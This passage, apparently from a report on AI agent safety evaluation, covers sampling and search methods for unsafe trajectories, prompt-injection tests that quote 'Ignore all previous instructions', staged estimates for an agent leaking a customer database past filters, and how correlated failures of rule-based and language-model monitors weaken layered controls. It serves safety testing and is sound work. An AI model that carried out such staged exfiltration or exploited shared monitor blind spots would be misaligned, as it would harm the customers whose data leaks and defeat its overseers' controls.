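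Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 requests from a safety benchmark. The two best models had average scores of 0.53 and 0.52. On some requests, all four models behaved safely when they always chose the most likely token. The larger Llama 3.1 model averaged 0.88 on those requests, so a single standard run had missed some unsafe behaviour.

The scores can also show whether a defence works. In seven tests with malicious instructions hidden in data the agent reads, a specific warning about such instructions raised the smaller Llama model's score from 0.40 to 0.83. A general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Removing the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" and the words around it from the attacks lowered all four models' scores, perhaps because the models had learned to recognise that kind of wording.

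A BOA search took two to six minutes per request on average. For most of the models, it used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. The main comparison was between BOA and a single run per request, so it doesn't show whether BOA finds more unsafe behaviour than 20 random runs would.

A safety benchmark scores individual requests that were chosen to cause trouble, whereas a quarter's deviation rate depends on the requests that customers sent. An average score of 0.53 on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that 47 percent of real trajectories would be unsafe.

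To make a claim about its customers' requests, the company would have to search a random sample of them. If it completed the search for 299 requests and found nothing unsafe, it could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of requests have an unsafe run above the likelihood limit. The clean-sample formula still applies because a search covers the randomness within each request but not the differences between requests. Searching all one million requests would take about 39,000 hours at 139 seconds each, the average for one of the models.

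The search would also show what the agent could have done last quarter, not what it did. BOA treats the environment's response as fixed once the agent has made a tool call, but a real customer might reply in many ways. The judge can also make errors, and a more thorough search doesn't correct them.

### Testing a task in stages

A harmful task may have several stages. To leak the customer database, for example, an agent might have to find a password, open the database, get past the filter and then get past the limit on outgoing data. Testers may never see it do all four in one run, but they can start it at each stage and check whether it completes that stage.

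In the example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, with ten failures at each of four stages, the 1 percent limit on completing the whole task covers 169 attempts at individual stages if failures reset progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that keeps its progress has more ways to succeed within the same number of attempts.

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of passing each stage. It fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5 percent when p is 8.8 percent. At that rate, the agent passes four stages in a row with probability 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. If the stage probabilities are unequal but make 40 failures just as likely, the probability of passing all four stages is lower.

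If every failure resets the agent's progress, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. Within B attempts, such a streak can end at B − 3 different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This bound stays within 1 percent for up to 169 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures between them. There are 210 ways to place four successes among ten attempts, and only seven of them put the successes in a row. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts, 1.2 percent in 11, and more than 99.9 percent in 169.

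The limit of 169 is slightly lower than necessary because the formula allows a winning streak to begin at any attempt, although one can begin only when the agent is at the first stage. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this, and covers every combination of stage probabilities consistent with the test results, raises the limit to 185.

To show directly that an agent completes the task less than once in 16,600 tries, testers would need about 61,000 full runs without a success, compared with 40 short tests. The table shows how the number of attempts covered depends on the number of stages and tests.

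| Stages | Clean tests per stage | Attempts covered if failures reset progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

If every trajectory of the support agent included one attempt, the agent would use up these 169 attempts in about 22 minutes. By the same formulas, covering a million attempts at a four-stage task takes 368 clean tests in total if failures reset progress, but about 4.5 million if they don't.

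The company can partly control which case applies. An agent that saves a stolen password in a shared file keeps its progress, even if the conversation ends. Clearing the agent's memory and cancelling exposed passwords after each failure would bring the system closer to a full reset.

The assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test is untested. It can fail, for example, if the agent reaches a stage in a more favourable state than the testers prepared, or finds a route that skips a stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research which found that estimates built up from stages can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

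### Combining the failure rates of several controls

Suppose a leak has to get past two controls, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both controls fail 1 time in 10,000. To support this figure, the company could test each control separately with 368 staged leaks, 736 in total, which would bound each failure rate at 1 percent with 97.5 percent confidence. Testing the two controls together would take 29,956 staged leaks to support the same figure with 95 percent confidence.

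The saving disappears if the failures have a common cause. For example, both controls might use the same customer list to recognise personal data. If 0.5 percent of customers are missing from the list, both controls miss every leak about them. Each control can still have a total failure rate of 1 percent, but both fail together on about 0.5 percent of attempted leaks, so about 50 in 10,000 get through instead of one.

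Without assuming anything about how the two controls' failures are related, the company can claim only that both fail together at most 1 percent of the time, which it could claim with one control alone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Bishop and Povyakalo's proof of the same limit. It shows that if a system fails only when all its parts fail, and those failures may be related in any way, testing the parts separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

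Dependence has a different effect when both controls have to work, as with a refund that needs both an identity check and an approval. The table compares the two arrangements for controls that each fail 1 percent of the time.

| Relation between the failures | Failure rate if both controls must work | Failure rate if either control is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 2 percent | 0 percent |
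| They are independent | 1.99 percent | 0.01 percent |
| They always coincide | 1 percent | 1 percent |

Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture in which every layer must work. One layer checks the agent's plan against instructions and policy, another checks whether the agent may operate in current conditions, and a third monitors its actions. In their illustration, a robot in a care setting has layers that succeed 95, 90 and 92 percent of the time. The failure rates could add up to 23 percent, so the guaranteed success rate is only 77 percent. Adding such layers covers more kinds of failure, but their failure rates can't be multiplied together to get a much smaller one.

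Bensalem and colleagues note that several layers could all fail at once if they rely on the same language model. They say that assuming independence is then too pessimistic, which is correct for their architecture because overlapping failures affect fewer runs in total. But the same assumption is far too optimistic for two controls that back each other up.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The controls were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges.

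| Controls | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5 and 10.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4 and 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |

The two judges both missed nearly five times as many actions as they would have if their misses were independent. By Yang's measure, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Combining different kinds of control therefore seems better than adding another language model. Improving one control may also fail to help. An extra set of rules cut the rule-based control's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

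These results don't show that rules and judges are independent in general. The rules and one judge both missed only seven actions, which is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 2.3 percent. In a set of actions from another source, where the rules missed more than half the cases, the overlap was much larger. No one designed actions to defeat both controls at once, as a determined attacker might.

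Independence is hardest to check for the best controls. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the correlation between controls' failures is undefined if one of them never fails in the test, and describes this kind of analysis as "uninformative" where the defenses are strong.

As with warning events, the company can avoid assuming independence by multiplying the first control's failure rate by the second's failure rate on the leaks that the first one missed. To show that the second rate is below 1 percent, the second control must stop all of 299 such leaks. But the first control misses only 1 leak in 100, so collecting 299 misses takes about 29,900 attempts, practically as many as testing both controls together.

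The company can also apply the PCAOB's rule for combined controls and treat the two leak controls as a single procedure. It would then count a deviation only when data gets past both controls, and base the sample size on the rate at which that happens. The resulting claim doesn't depend on why the controls fail together.

If the company can't run that many tests, it can explicitly allow for failures with a common cause. Reliability engineers do this with the beta factor, the share of one control's failures whose cause also disables the other. If two controls each fail 1 percent of the time and the beta factor is 10 percent, they fail together about 0.11 percent of the time, 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even a beta factor of 1 percent nearly doubles the joint failure rate expected under independence. The company has to justify the factor it chooses, including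 the factor of zero it assumes if it treats the controls as independent.
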